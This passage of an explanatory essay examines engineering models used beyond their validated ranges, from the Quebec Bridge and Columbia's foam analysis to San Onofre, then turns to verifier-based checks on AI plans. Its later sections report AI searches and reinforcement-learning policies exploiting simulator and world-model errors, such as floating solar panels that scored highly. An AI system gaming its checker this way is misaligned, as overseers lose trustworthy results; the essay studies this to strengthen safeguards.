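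The members were among the largest that anyone had made. Each was about 17 m long and contained about half a square metre of steel, divided among four upright ribs. A light lattice of steel angles joined the ribs so that they would act as a single column. In a perfectly straight column the lattice carries almost nothing. A real column is slightly bowed, and a compressive load *P* on a column of length *L* with a bow of *e* at its middle puts a sideways force on the lattice of up to

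$$V = \frac{\pi P e}{L}$$

An ordinary bridge member of the same length, carrying 6 MN with a bow of 5 mm, has a *V* of about 5 kN. Almost any lattice a builder would choose can carry that, so engineers had sized lattices largely by custom. The Quebec member carried about 60 MN, so the same bow produces a *V* of 54 kN.

Two days before the collapse, the inspector on site measured a bow of about 50 mm in one member, up from about 20 mm a week earlier. With a 50 mm bow, *V* is about 540 kN, a hundred times the value for the ordinary member. A lattice under that much force stretches, which lets the ribs bow further and increases the force again. In scale-model tests for the royal commission that investigated the collapse, the rivets holding the lattice failed first, which supported this explanation.

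Besides the lattice, the commission blamed the error in the weight, which it found serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the members had been strong enough. Cooper supervised the work from New York, and nobody on site had the authority and experience to stop construction.

The column rules had no stated range, but engineers partly knew their limits because the tests had used much smaller columns. No machine of the time could load a member like Quebec's to failure. The commission concluded that the profession did not yet know enough about steel columns to design such large ones economically. The replacement bridge, opened in 1917, had more than twice as much steel in its main compression members. Codes eventually replaced custom with a calculation for lattices. AISC's current specification requires a lattice to resist a sideways force equal to 2 percent of the column's compressive strength.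 For a column with a strength of 60 MN, that is 1.2 MN, more than twice the force in the Quebec lattice two days before the collapse.

### Do bridge failures come every thirty years?

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures were about thirty years apart. Two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970, at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne, which extends the series to five dates, with gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. The usual explanation is that thirty years is about the length of an engineer's career, so the people who developed a type of bridge and know what they left out are replaced by successors who learned only the method.

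The regular spacing of these failures could result from how they were selected. If three dates fell at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that all four gaps would be between 28 and 33 years is about one in 4,000. But Sibly and Walker did not start with these dates. If thirty serious bridge failures had occurred at random times in that period, there would be 4,060 ways to choose three of them, and on average about one choice would be as regular as the real sequence. The true number of serious failures was far higher, since dozens of American railway bridges fell in some years of the nineteenth century. Restricting the list to new types of bridge shortens it, but somebody still has to decide which failures qualify.

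The explanation also does not match a thirty-year cycle, because the designers of Tacoma Narrows had lost knowledge that was almost a century old. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges between the 1830s and the 1850s, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had stiffened his decks against it.

The American engineer Henry Petroski extended the sequence and suggested that the next major failure would come around 2000, perhaps in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers. No such collapse occurred. The nearest event was at London's Millennium Bridge, a very shallow suspension footbridge, which swayed sideways under the crowd on its opening day in June 2000. The authorities closed it two days later. People on a moving deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, and enough of them can make the movement grow. Japanese researchers had described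 this effect on another footbridge in 1993, but the British loading code dealt only with the vertical force of footsteps. The episode supports Sibly and Walker's account of how a minor effect becomes a major one, but it is weak evidence for a thirty-year cycle of collapses, because the bridge only swayed and later reopened with dampers.

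## Why did warnings about model limits not change decisions on Columbia and at San Onofre?

Most designers of the early monopiles did not know they had left the tested range. During the space shuttle *Columbia*'s 2003 flight, and during the design of new steam generators for the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, engineers questioned a model in time for someone to act, but their organisations relied on the results anyway.

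### Crater and the foam

About 81 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's official report, describes how engineers at NASA and its contractors assessed the strike while the crew was in orbit.

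Light, brittle tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, protected its leading edge. To estimate damage to the tiles, engineers at Boeing used a formula called Crater:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here *p* is the depth of the hole. The debris has length *L*, diameter *d* and density ρ<sub>P</sub>, and *V* is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the tile. *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating, and *S*<sub>T</sub> and ρ<sub>T</sub> are the tile's strength and density. The formula dates from 1966, in the Apollo era, and originally estimated damage from tiny meteoroids. Engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985.

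The tests behind the tile version used ice in 1978 and foam in 1979 and 1999. No piece was larger than 3 cubic inches, a little more than a golf ball, and each hit a single tile, although the shuttle's tiles sit side by side. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle.

Crater did have stated limits, and the Board lists them beside the values for *Columbia*:

| Input | Validated range | *Columbia*'s foam |
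|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Only the diameter is outside its range, by a factor of three. The extrapolation was much larger than it appears in the table, because volume is not one of the inputs. A cylinder 2 inches wide and 40 inches long would be within the ranges, but it has about 42 times the volume of the largest test piece. Here again, the ranges include a combination of inputs that no test covered, even though the formula has only four limits.

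Accounts of the Columbia accident put the foam at 400 to 640 times the volume of the largest test piece, depending on the estimate of the foam's size.

| Estimate | Size in inches | Cubic inches | Ratio to largest test piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's larger estimate during the flight | 20 × 16 × 6 | 1,920 | 640 |
| The Board's best estimate | 20 × 10 × 6 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Boeing's smaller estimate during the flight | 20 × 20 × 2 | 800 | 267 |
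| Cylinder used in the calculation | 20 long, 6 wide | 565 | 188 |

One passage in the Board's report gives 1,200 cubic inches as the initial estimate, but that matches neither of the sizes Boeing worked out during the flight. Which size is used hardly matters, because even the smallest ratio is far outside the range of the tests.

The coating speed *V*\* was also extrapolated, though less visibly. *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, a slide from the analysis during the flight, gives about 200 feet per second for a piece of 3 cubic inches and notes that the value varies with the size of the piece. The foam struck at an angle under 20 degrees. At 15 degrees and 700 feet per second, its velocity perpendicular to the tile is 181 feet per second, so Crater would predict no hole with the tested value of *V*\*. Larger pieces break the coating at lower speeds, so the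 analysts needed a value for a piece far larger than any in the tests. For the same impact, the predicted hole would be 38 percent deeper if *V*\* were 50 instead of 100.

### Why engineers discounted the deep hole

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. If that was right, the foam had exposed the wing's aluminium frame, which could burn through during re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team gave two reasons for thinking the real damage was less severe.

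The engineers assessing the foam strike on Columbia regarded Crater as conservative because it had predicted deeper holes than the small test pieces actually made. But that comparison covered only small pieces. A model's bias can change outside its range as easily as its accuracy can, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes Crater's precision there as unknown. The slide on the tile evidence also included a reason for doubt, which was that foam could do significant damage once it got through the coating, and that small changes in energy above that point made a large difference.

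The team also noted that the formula leaves out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. This is a better argument, because the layer is a real feature of the tile and would reduce the depth. But nobody had measured how well it stops a piece of foam the size of a suitcase. The team had found two reasons why the damage might be less than predicted, but it could also have asked whether a block that hits several tiles at once does more harm than a pellet that hits one.

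The person who ran Crater also had reservations about applying it to such a large piece. He had formal training and a certificate from Boeing, but had used the program only twice before. He did not consult the more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, who had performed or overseen this work until Boeing moved it to Houston that month.

The Columbia analysts wrote near the end of their slide that the flight conditions were far outside the test database, with a foam volume of 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3 in the tests. But the slide's title, in the largest type, described the test data as indicating "conservatism", and a manager who read only the title would have been reassured. The Board found that nobody fully presented the assumptions and uncertainty in the team's analysis to the mission's managers.

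A clearer slide might not have helped, because managers had largely made up their minds before the analysis began. On 17 January, the day after launch, senior people at NASA and the contractor United Space Alliance agreed that the foam strike was of low concern and could wait until after the holiday weekend. One reason recorded in the log was the toughness of the leading edge. On 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, told the team there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. She was more interested in why NASA had judged it safe to keep flying after earlier foam losses, since the next launch depended on that reasoning. When she read the reasoning later that morning, she wrote that it "was lousy then and still is".

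The Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures of the wing taken from the ground, because it could not say how dangerous the damage was without knowing where the foam had hit. The Board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. NASA's managers decided not to ask for pictures. The team had no formal place in the shuttle programme's procedures, so no manager was responsible for acting on what it needed.

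### The leading edge

The foam had damaged the leading edge, which Crater did not cover. For the leading-edge panels, analysts had a similar formula based on 1984 tests with ice cylinders 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long. It was meant to help designers choose panels thick enough to withstand ice, which engineers at the time considered the only realistic threat.

This formula indicated that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. A separate study of the foam's path identified 15 possible strike regions. Only one involved the leading edge, at an angle of 21 degrees, so the formula predicted penetration there. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that foam striking at up to 21 degrees would not penetrate. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

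The damage foam can do depends on its mass as well as its density. An ice cylinder of the tested size weighs about 34 grams, while the Board's best estimate of the foam's size gives about 760 grams, so at the same speed the foam carries about 22 times the energy. But foam also crushes and spreads the load over a larger area, so without a test, either could have been the more damaging.

After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board commissioned an independent analysis of the impact from Southwest Research Institute. The analysis, which appears in the Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), helped set the conditions for gas gun tests. In one test, a 1.6-pound foam block fired at 768 feet per second left a 3-inch crack in a panel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foam Test Shows Impact Doomed Columbia* (2003). On 7 July, a 1.67-pound piece fired at 777 feet per second made a hole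 16 inches (400 mm) square, which surprised the testers, as Warwick reported in the aviation press.

The speeds in the two tests differed by about 1 percent, so the outcome presumably depends heavily on details such as where the foam lands on a panel. The hole in *Columbia*'s wing was probably smaller than the one in the July test. Spaceflight Now reported that board member James Hallock estimated its width at 6 to 10 inches, because a larger hole would probably have caused the shuttle to break up before it reached Texas. The tests do show that foam could penetrate a panel, which the team had ruled out without testing.

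The Board judged that the panels had much higher impact resistance than their specifications required (findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now). A belief that the panels were tough was therefore correct relative to the specifications, but it was no guide to kinds of impact that the specifications did not cover.

NASA had faced a similar question before the 1986 launch of *Challenger*, which broke apart after 73 seconds because hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because the forecast was around freezing and the coldest seals on any earlier launch had been at about 12 °C. Their charts dealt mostly with flights on which seals had suffered damage, some of them in warm weather, so the link with cold looked weak. The link is clear when the undamaged flights are included, since seals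 suffered damage on all four flights at 17 °C or below but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. Four cold flights could not establish what would happen near freezing, but they were a good reason to wait. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after NASA objected. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that the commission investigating *Challenger* found NASA had required the contractor to prove the launch unsafe, a rule under which a lack of data counts in favour of launching.

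### What NASA now requires of a model

A 2004 NASA report called for an agency-wide standard on models. It asked for interfaces that prevent users from entering out-of-bounds values, a request that NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2008) was meant to meet. A version of Crater with such an interface would have rejected a diameter of 6 inches.

The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. Several of them bear directly on what happened to Crater:

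- Developers must record the domain of validation, the region of inputs in which the model's results compare well with reality, as well as the wider limits beyond which the model does not work at all.
- Before using a model, the responsible person must compare the proposed use with the permitted ones.
- Anyone who uses a model outside its permitted uses or its domain of validation must attach a warning to the results. It has to give the limit exceeded, by how much, and an assessment of the consequences.
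- Reports to decision makers must include explicit warnings about broken limits and assumptions, with at least a rough estimate of their effect. They must also give the qualifications of the people who ran the model and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

Under these rules, the managers of *Columbia*'s flight should have been told the volume figures, that the engineer had limited experience with Crater, and what the extrapolation could mean. That would have informed them better than a line near the bottom of a slide.

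The standard's weak point is the assessment of consequences. When a model is used far outside its data, nobody knows how wrong it is, which is the reason for the warning. The team could have satisfied the standard's wording by writing that Crater tends to overpredict and that the real damage was probably less. The standard also lets analysts report that they have no estimate of uncertainty. That is honest, but managers under schedule pressure may not treat it as a reason to act.

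The request for interfaces that block bad inputs has become a recommendation in a list of practices that a project should consider, and reporting dissenting technical opinions is also only recommended. The standard applies where a programme's directives call for it, and NASA's technical authorities can approve exceptions. NASA probably has good reasons for some of this flexibility, because it designs for conditions that nobody can reproduce on the ground, such as landing on other planets, and a rule against all extrapolation would stop much of that work. But it leaves warnings as the main protection.

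### Vibrating tubes at San Onofre

In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator and boils the water outside them. The steam drives the turbine. The tube walls keep the radioactive water apart from the rest of the plant. Southern California Edison, which operated San Onofre, had replaced the steam generators of both its working reactors, Units 2 and 3, with new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (MHI).

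On 31 January 2012, after 11 months of operation with the new equipment, an alarm in Unit 3 signalled a leak, and the operators shut the reactor down. NRC's inspection report *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013) puts the leak at about 75 US gallons (280 litres) a day, half the licence limit, and the radiation dose to the public was negligible. But 326 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against their neighbours. When Edison tested 129 tubes under pressure, eight failed.

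The cause was fluid-elastic instability. When fluid flows across a bundle of tubes and one tube moves slightly, the gaps around it change, which changes the force of the fluid on the tube. At low speed, friction and the surrounding fluid damp the motion out. Above a critical speed, the flow adds more energy in each cycle than damping removes, so the vibration grows until the tube hits something. Engineers estimate the critical speed with a formula named after H. J. Connors, a researcher at Westinghouse:

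$$U_c \propto K\sqrt{\frac{h}{\rho}}, \qquad \mathrm{SR} = \frac{U}{U_c}$$

*K* is a constant from experiments, *h* is the damping and ρ is the density of the fluid around the tube. The stability ratio, SR, is the actual flow speed between the tubes divided by the critical speed, and designers keep it below 1. Westinghouse and Mitsubishi used considerably different values for *K* and *h*, so the constants in this empirical correlation, too, depend on the tests used to derive them.

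Each San Onofre steam generator had 9,727 tubes bent into a U at the top. The bend is the most vulnerable part because the fluid there moves fast and is mostly steam. V-shaped anti-vibration bars between the tubes hold the tubes in place. Mitsubishi's designers required an SR below 1 even if one of a tube's twelve contacts with these bars gave no support.

To calculate SR, they used two of their own programs. FIT-III calculated the speed and density of the steam and water around the tubes, and FIVATS used these results to calculate vibration. After the leak, the NRC compared FIT-III with ATHOS, an industry program dating from the 1980s, and concluded that FIT-III had given speeds in the U-bends 2.5 to 3 times too low. FIT-III had also given a peak void fraction, the share of the volume that is vapour, of 0.95, compared with 0.996 from ATHOS. These values leave 5 percent and 0.4 percent of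 the volume as liquid, a twelvefold difference.

According to the NRC, the true density was 2.5 to 3 times lower than FIT-III's. This partly offset the error in speed, because SR rises with both speed and density. If the true speed was 2.5 times higher and the true density 2.5 times lower, the true SR is 2.5 divided by √2.5, or about 1.6 times the calculated one. The NRC puts the calculated SR 20 to 40 percent below the true one, so a tube with a calculated SR of 0.7 could have a true SR of nearly 1.2. With the ATHOS values, some tubes had an SR above 1 under Mitsubishi's own design rule.

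### The concerns about FIT-III

The NRC found that Edison's staff had questioned FIT-III's results and suitability "on numerous occasions" during the design but then accepted what Mitsubishi proposed. Mitsubishi's consultants, who had experience with large steam generators, also raised concerns about the program and about particular results, but Mitsubishi did not rigorously evaluate all of these concerns.

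The retainer bars, a smaller part of the design, have a similar history. They hold the anti-vibration bars in position, and those at San Onofre were about 24 inches long, compared with 7 to 13 inches in other designs, and only 0.19 inches thick. A bar's natural frequency falls with the square of its length, and the natural frequency of these bars was about a fifth that of bars in other designs. Mitsubishi assumed that it was high enough to rule out vibration and did not calculate it. Edison asked why there was no analysis and accepted the answer without checking it independently. Mitsubishi added chromium plating to reduce wear. The bars then vibrated and wore into the tubes, and Edison had to plug 94 tubes near them in each unit.

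Edison's engineers were in a weaker position than a code committee or a regulator, because Mitsubishi had the program and most of the expertise. They could have commissioned a second calculation with ATHOS, and the later comparison suggests it would have revealed the problem. But neither the schedule nor the contract depended on an answer to their questions, so Mitsubishi could respond with only an assurance.

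### A wrong model, or one outside its range?

Fluid speeds up between tubes, and the vibration formula uses the speed in the gap. The NRC found that the gap speeds from FIT-III had not been properly adapted to the triangular tube layout at San Onofre. This is similar to using the approach speed instead of the gap speed in a heat-transfer formula for tube rows. An NRC inspection of Mitsubishi also found poor control over the exchange of thermal and vibration analyses between its design section and its research centre.

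The FIT-III error was closer to a wrong model than to a model used outside its range. The designers meant FIT-III to handle the pressure, temperature and flow of these steam generators, so a check on those inputs would have passed. A stated limit on the tube layout might have caught the error, but only if somebody had known that the layout affected the output.

The vibration check had a different fault. A U-shaped tube can vibrate out of its own plane, towards the bars on either side, or within the plane, sliding along them. The bars were there mainly to stop out-of-plane motion, and designers across the industry checked only for that. They believed that in-plane instability could occur only after out-of-plane instability, and no exception had been seen in an operating steam generator. But laboratory experiments had produced in-plane instability, according to the EPRI Journal (2018), published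 by the electricity industry's research institute. The tubes that wore against each other were vibrating in the plane.

More accurate speeds from FIT-III would probably have led Mitsubishi to change the design, and more margin against motion in one direction might have helped in the other. But even with FIT-III fully corrected, a designer could have failed to check the motion that caused the damage. The formula was within its range for the checks the designers made, but those checks left out that motion.

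The retainer bars are the clearest case of extrapolation. Mitsubishi's assumption about their frequency was reasonable for short, thick bars, but the new bars were longer and thinner than any it had used before.

### Three accounts of the same failure

The maker, the operator and the regulator agree that in-plane fluid-elastic instability wore the tubes, but they emphasize different things. MHI's *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* focuses on mechanisms, and distinguishes wear caused by the in-plane instability from wear caused by vibrating retainer bars or by ordinary random vibration against the anti-vibration bars. The NRC reports that MHI traced the instability to weak contact forces between the tubes and the anti-vibration bars, which were not enough to prevent in-plane motion. These forces were lower in Unit 3 than in Unit 2, which would explain why only two tubes in Unit 2 had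 worn against each other.

Southern California Edison lists three contributing causes: high local steam speed, a high proportion of steam, and weak contact forces. An NRC inspection team concluded in 2012 that the design did not provide enough margin to prevent the instability. The 2013 report treats the matter as a failure of design control by Edison, which was legally responsible for checking its supplier's work. Only this report explains why the questions about FIT-III had no effect. The maker's and operator's explanations of the mechanism are compatible with it, but they could suggest that better bars would have been enough.

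Westinghouse questioned whether Unit 2 had the same problem. It thought the wear there might have come from two tubes lying very close together, because the marks on the bars did not extend beyond the bars' width, as they would if the tubes had slid along them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* examined "missed opportunities" in the agency's own 2009 inspection under that rule, which lets plants make some changes without prior approval.

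### What a forced stop would have changed

Kaizer and colleagues rank a program that stops above one that only prints a warning. If Crater had stopped when the engineer entered a diameter of 6 inches, the team would have had no number for the tiles. The managers might then have found the team's request for pictures harder to refuse, because there would have been no other way to estimate the damage. But the managers' confidence came mainly from past flights and from the supposed toughness of the leading edge. A stop would also have removed the one tile calculation that predicted a deep hole, and the managers might have taken the missing result to mean there was no problem.

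The engineers made the decisive extrapolation, about the leading edge, by judgement after they had used the formula, so no program could have blocked it. A rule would have had to bind people instead, for example by requiring NASA to photograph the wing whenever the debris was larger than the test pieces. *Columbia* was also already in orbit, so continuing as planned was the default. For *Challenger*, a limit on seal temperature would have had a safe default, waiting for warmer weather, but managers who could withdraw the engineers' advice could probably have waived the limit too.

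At San Onofre, people raised questions, but there was apparently no printed warning. An automatic input check would probably not have stopped the calculation, because the error lay in how FIT-III's speeds were applied to the tube layout. A requirement to resolve every concern in writing before manufacture, or to repeat the calculation with a second program, would have been more likely to catch the error.

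After the leak, Edison could not restart Unit 2 until the NRC was satisfied, and in October 2012 it proposed to run the reactor at 70 percent power. Both Mitsubishi and Westinghouse had adapted Connors' formula to in-plane vibration, but their results depended on how many bars in a row they assumed had stopped working, and no experiments supported that assumption. With every bar working, neither calculation predicted instability even at full power.

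NRC inspectors then asked whether these calculations were right about the damping that thin films of liquid between tube and bar provide at low frequencies. Their question led to new tests in Canada and Japan, and Edison decided it had to revise its assessments. Questions about FIT-III during the design had no such effect, because nobody needed permission to continue.

The stop also had a downside. In June 2013, before it had finished the revision, Edison announced that it would close both reactors. The NRC ended its review without deciding whether Unit 2 could have run safely at reduced power.

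## What changes when an AI system, not an engineer, searches for the design or plan?

Mitsubishi's engineers designed a steam generator and then used a model to check it. Some AI safety researchers want a similar check on plans that AI systems produce. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes one with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier looks for a proof that the plan meets the specification according to the world model, or for an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. For a cooling system, the world model would include heat-transfer formulas, the specification might be a maximum pipe-wall temperature, and the verifier would have to show that no pipe exceeds it. A world model used this way is called a plan-checking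 model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly rank higher still. The formulas in a design code would probably fall in the audited group. They also require the world model to represent the "domain of applicability" of its parts. Even for a model built on basic physics, the specification should forbid plans that take the system outside the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate, which makes the validity range a constraint on the plan.

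Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that passes the check is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 percent and 100 steps, that is about 90 percent. They also argue that an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous, complicated plans only if accurate world models were possible. Even if that is true, the people checking the plan might not have such a model. The value of ε also has to hold for the steps the AI system chose, which may be far from typical.

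The proposal has changed since 2024. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme on it called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that he cancelled a phase for developing specialised AI systems because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same abilities. In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18 million for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks countries are less likely than before to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks.

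The programme focuses first on cybersecurity. Software follows rules that people wrote, so proofs about it need fewer fitted formulas than proofs about a cooling system. But the programme also aims at physical systems such as energy grids. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. The validity range of a fitted formula is one of those assumptions. She also wants monitors that check during operation whether observations still match the model.

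### Why an optimizer finds a model's errors

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to use. One reason is that accuracy is an average over a set of conditions, and an optimizer doesn't choose conditions from that set at random.

Engineers mostly start from designs that have worked and change them a little. These changes can add up to a very different design, as the monopiles and the Quebec Bridge show, but this usually takes years, and somebody may notice a problem in that time. An optimizer can make as large a change in one run. It keeps the plan the model scores highest, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

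A search that picks the plan with the best score tends to overrate that plan, even if the model has no systematic bias. Suppose many plans are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. An engineer who compares three plans and picks the best score will, on average, overrate the chosen plan by about 4 percent. A program that compares 1,000 plans will overrate its choice by about 16 percent, and one that compares a million by about 24 percent. A safety factor based on the model's scatter would be the same in each case, so it could be enough for the engineer but not for the program.

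This problem is worse where the model is too optimistic. In the boiling example, the model overstated the critical heat flux in one sixty-fourth of the tested region. A designer with no reason to prefer that part of the region would rarely end up there, but a program searching for the highest permitted power would favour it because the limit appears looser there.

### A pump that runs too slowly

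Suppose an AI planner has to cool a pipe with an inside diameter of 10 mm using as little pumping power as possible. The inner wall receives 10,440 W/m² of heat from the pipe's surroundings and may be at most 10 °C hotter than the water, which has a Prandtl number of 7 and a thermal conductivity of 0.6 W/(m·K). The planner can change only the flow speed, and the plan-checking model predicts the wall temperature with the Dittus–Boelter correlation.

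In turbulent flow, pumping power rises with roughly the 2.75th power of speed, and predicted heat transfer with the 0.8th. Halving the speed therefore saves about 85 percent of the power but costs only 43 percent of the heat transfer. The planner keeps slowing the pump until the predicted wall temperature reaches the limit, which happens at a Reynolds number of 1,500:

$$\mathrm{Nu} = 0.023 \times 1500^{0.8} \times 7^{0.4} \approx 17.4, \qquad \Delta T = \frac{q''D}{\mathrm{Nu}\,k} \approx 10\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

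Here *q*″ is the heat flux and Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the wall and the water. But flow at Re = 1,500 is laminar, and with a constant heat flux its Nu is only 4.36. The wall is then about 40 °C hotter than the water, four times the permitted difference.

A safety factor would not have helped much. With a 25 percent margin on heat transfer, the planner would choose a Reynolds number of about 1,980. That flow is still laminar, so the wall would still be 40 °C hotter.

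A checker can reject the plan with a single comparison of Re against a lower limit, without knowing the laminar value. The planner then moves to the allowed plan with the lowest pumping power. The table shows how the result depends on the limit, with pumping power per metre of pipe calculated from the laminar and Blasius friction formulas.

| Formula and lower limit on Re | Re of the chosen plan | Predicted Δ*T* | Probable Δ*T* | Pumping power |
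|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dittus–Boelter, no limit | 1,500 | 10 °C | 40 °C | 0.6 mW |
| Dittus–Boelter, 2,300 | 2,300 | 7 °C | 11 to 40 °C | 1 to 2 mW |
| Dittus–Boelter, 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 °C | 2 °C | 124 mW |
| Gnielinski, 4,000 | 4,000 | 5.5 °C | 5.5 °C | 10 mW |

The planner always ends up exactly on the limit, because slower flow takes less power. An engineer who normally works at Re = 50,000 may never notice whether a handbook gives the lower limit for Dittus–Boelter as 2,300 or 10,000, but the choice determines whether the wall overheats in the planner's plan. A plan at the stricter limit is safe but uses far more power than necessary. A better model, Gnielinski's formula with the limit he later recommended, allows a plan that needs about a twelfth as much.

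### Searches over fitted models and simulators

Engineers often replace a slow simulation or a real plant with a fitted model, called a surrogate, and search it for the best design. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, compared two ways to limit such a search. They generated eight sets of data points with two inputs each, some with holes or in separate clusters, and trained a small neural network on each set to imitate a known formula. A program then searched for the network's lowest prediction, either within the convex hull of the data or within a tighter boundary that another algorithm had learned from the data.

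| Shape of the data | Error at the optimum, convex hull | Error at the optimum, tighter boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the banana-shaped data, the hull included the empty space inside the curve, and the search went there. The network predicted a value of −5.2, but the true value was about +3.3. Within the tighter boundary, the best prediction was −4.3, which was nearly right. In seven of the eight cases, the looser hull produced a more attractive prediction, and in five of those the prediction was much less accurate. Even for the plain box, a few stray points had stretched the hull into areas with hardly any data.

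These problems were artificial, so the researchers could check the answers. They also applied the method to a sulphur recovery unit at an Italian plant, using about 10,000 records with 20 inputs. The data had holes and a separate cluster, so a hull around the data would have been a poor limit. But they had no physical model of the plant, so they could not test whether the recommended air flow was right.

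A model derived from physics can have the same problem. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a large language model (LLM) to write and revise programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions. A simulator traced sunlight through each arrangement and calculated a day's energy. The first search found designs about four times as productive as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in the air. The researchers changed the scoring to penalize unconnected panels, and the next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator did not detect such thin gaps, so simulated light passed through solid material.

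Both kinds of design fit inside the permitted space, so limits on the panels' coordinates would not have excluded them. The simulator's validity also depended on conditions that nobody had needed to write down, because no human designer would have proposed a floating panel. After the researchers fixed both faults, the best design with the same panel area as an open cube, an earlier human design, produced 2.9 percent more energy than the cube. This improvement is much more believable than the first one, though it is still a simulated result for a single summer day.

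Not every search ends this way. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an AI agent that changed about 1,650 values in the computer model of a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. It lowered the calculated strain by a third for 19 dollars' worth of LLM use. A design from an earlier trial also did better than the original in a separate, more detailed simulation that the agent had not used. Its strain was 14 percent lower, and at full expansion the damage at its worst spot was 63 percent lower. The second simulation is a good test because the search could not have adapted to its errors. But it is still a simulation, and the researchers have not yet shown that the method works on other parts.

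### Penalties and stops in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by rewarding good results. In the offline version, the policy learns only from a fixed set of past records, for instance because trial and error on a real robot would be dangerous. Some methods fit a world model to the records and train the policy on runs simulated with that model. The policy can then learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as the planner exploited Dittus–Boelter.

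Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, set the pattern for dealing with this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, gives the formula behind MOPO:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s* falls by a penalty that depends on the model's uncertainty *u* and is scaled by the constant λ. Designers usually take *u* from the disagreement among several models trained on the same records. MOReL instead ends the simulated run with a large penalty when the run enters an unknown state. Kaizer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a program that issues a warning and one that stops.

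*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated a MOPO-style experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. Without an uncertainty penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but entered more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced both the reward and the uncertainty. The paper also describes a way to train world models that stayed coherent for 160 steps, while a standard model collapsed soon after its 32-step training horizon. But policies trained with the two models showed no clear difference, so a model that predicts further ahead doesn't necessarily produce a better plan.

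*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the penalty but still stops an imagined run when the model's uncertainty reaches a threshold. The method takes this threshold from the model's uncertainties on the recorded data and never sets it above the highest of them. Uncertainty also varied widely within that data, and the model was much less certain about rarely visited states than common ones. Earlier methods also capped the length of every run, which cut runs short even where the model was accurate.

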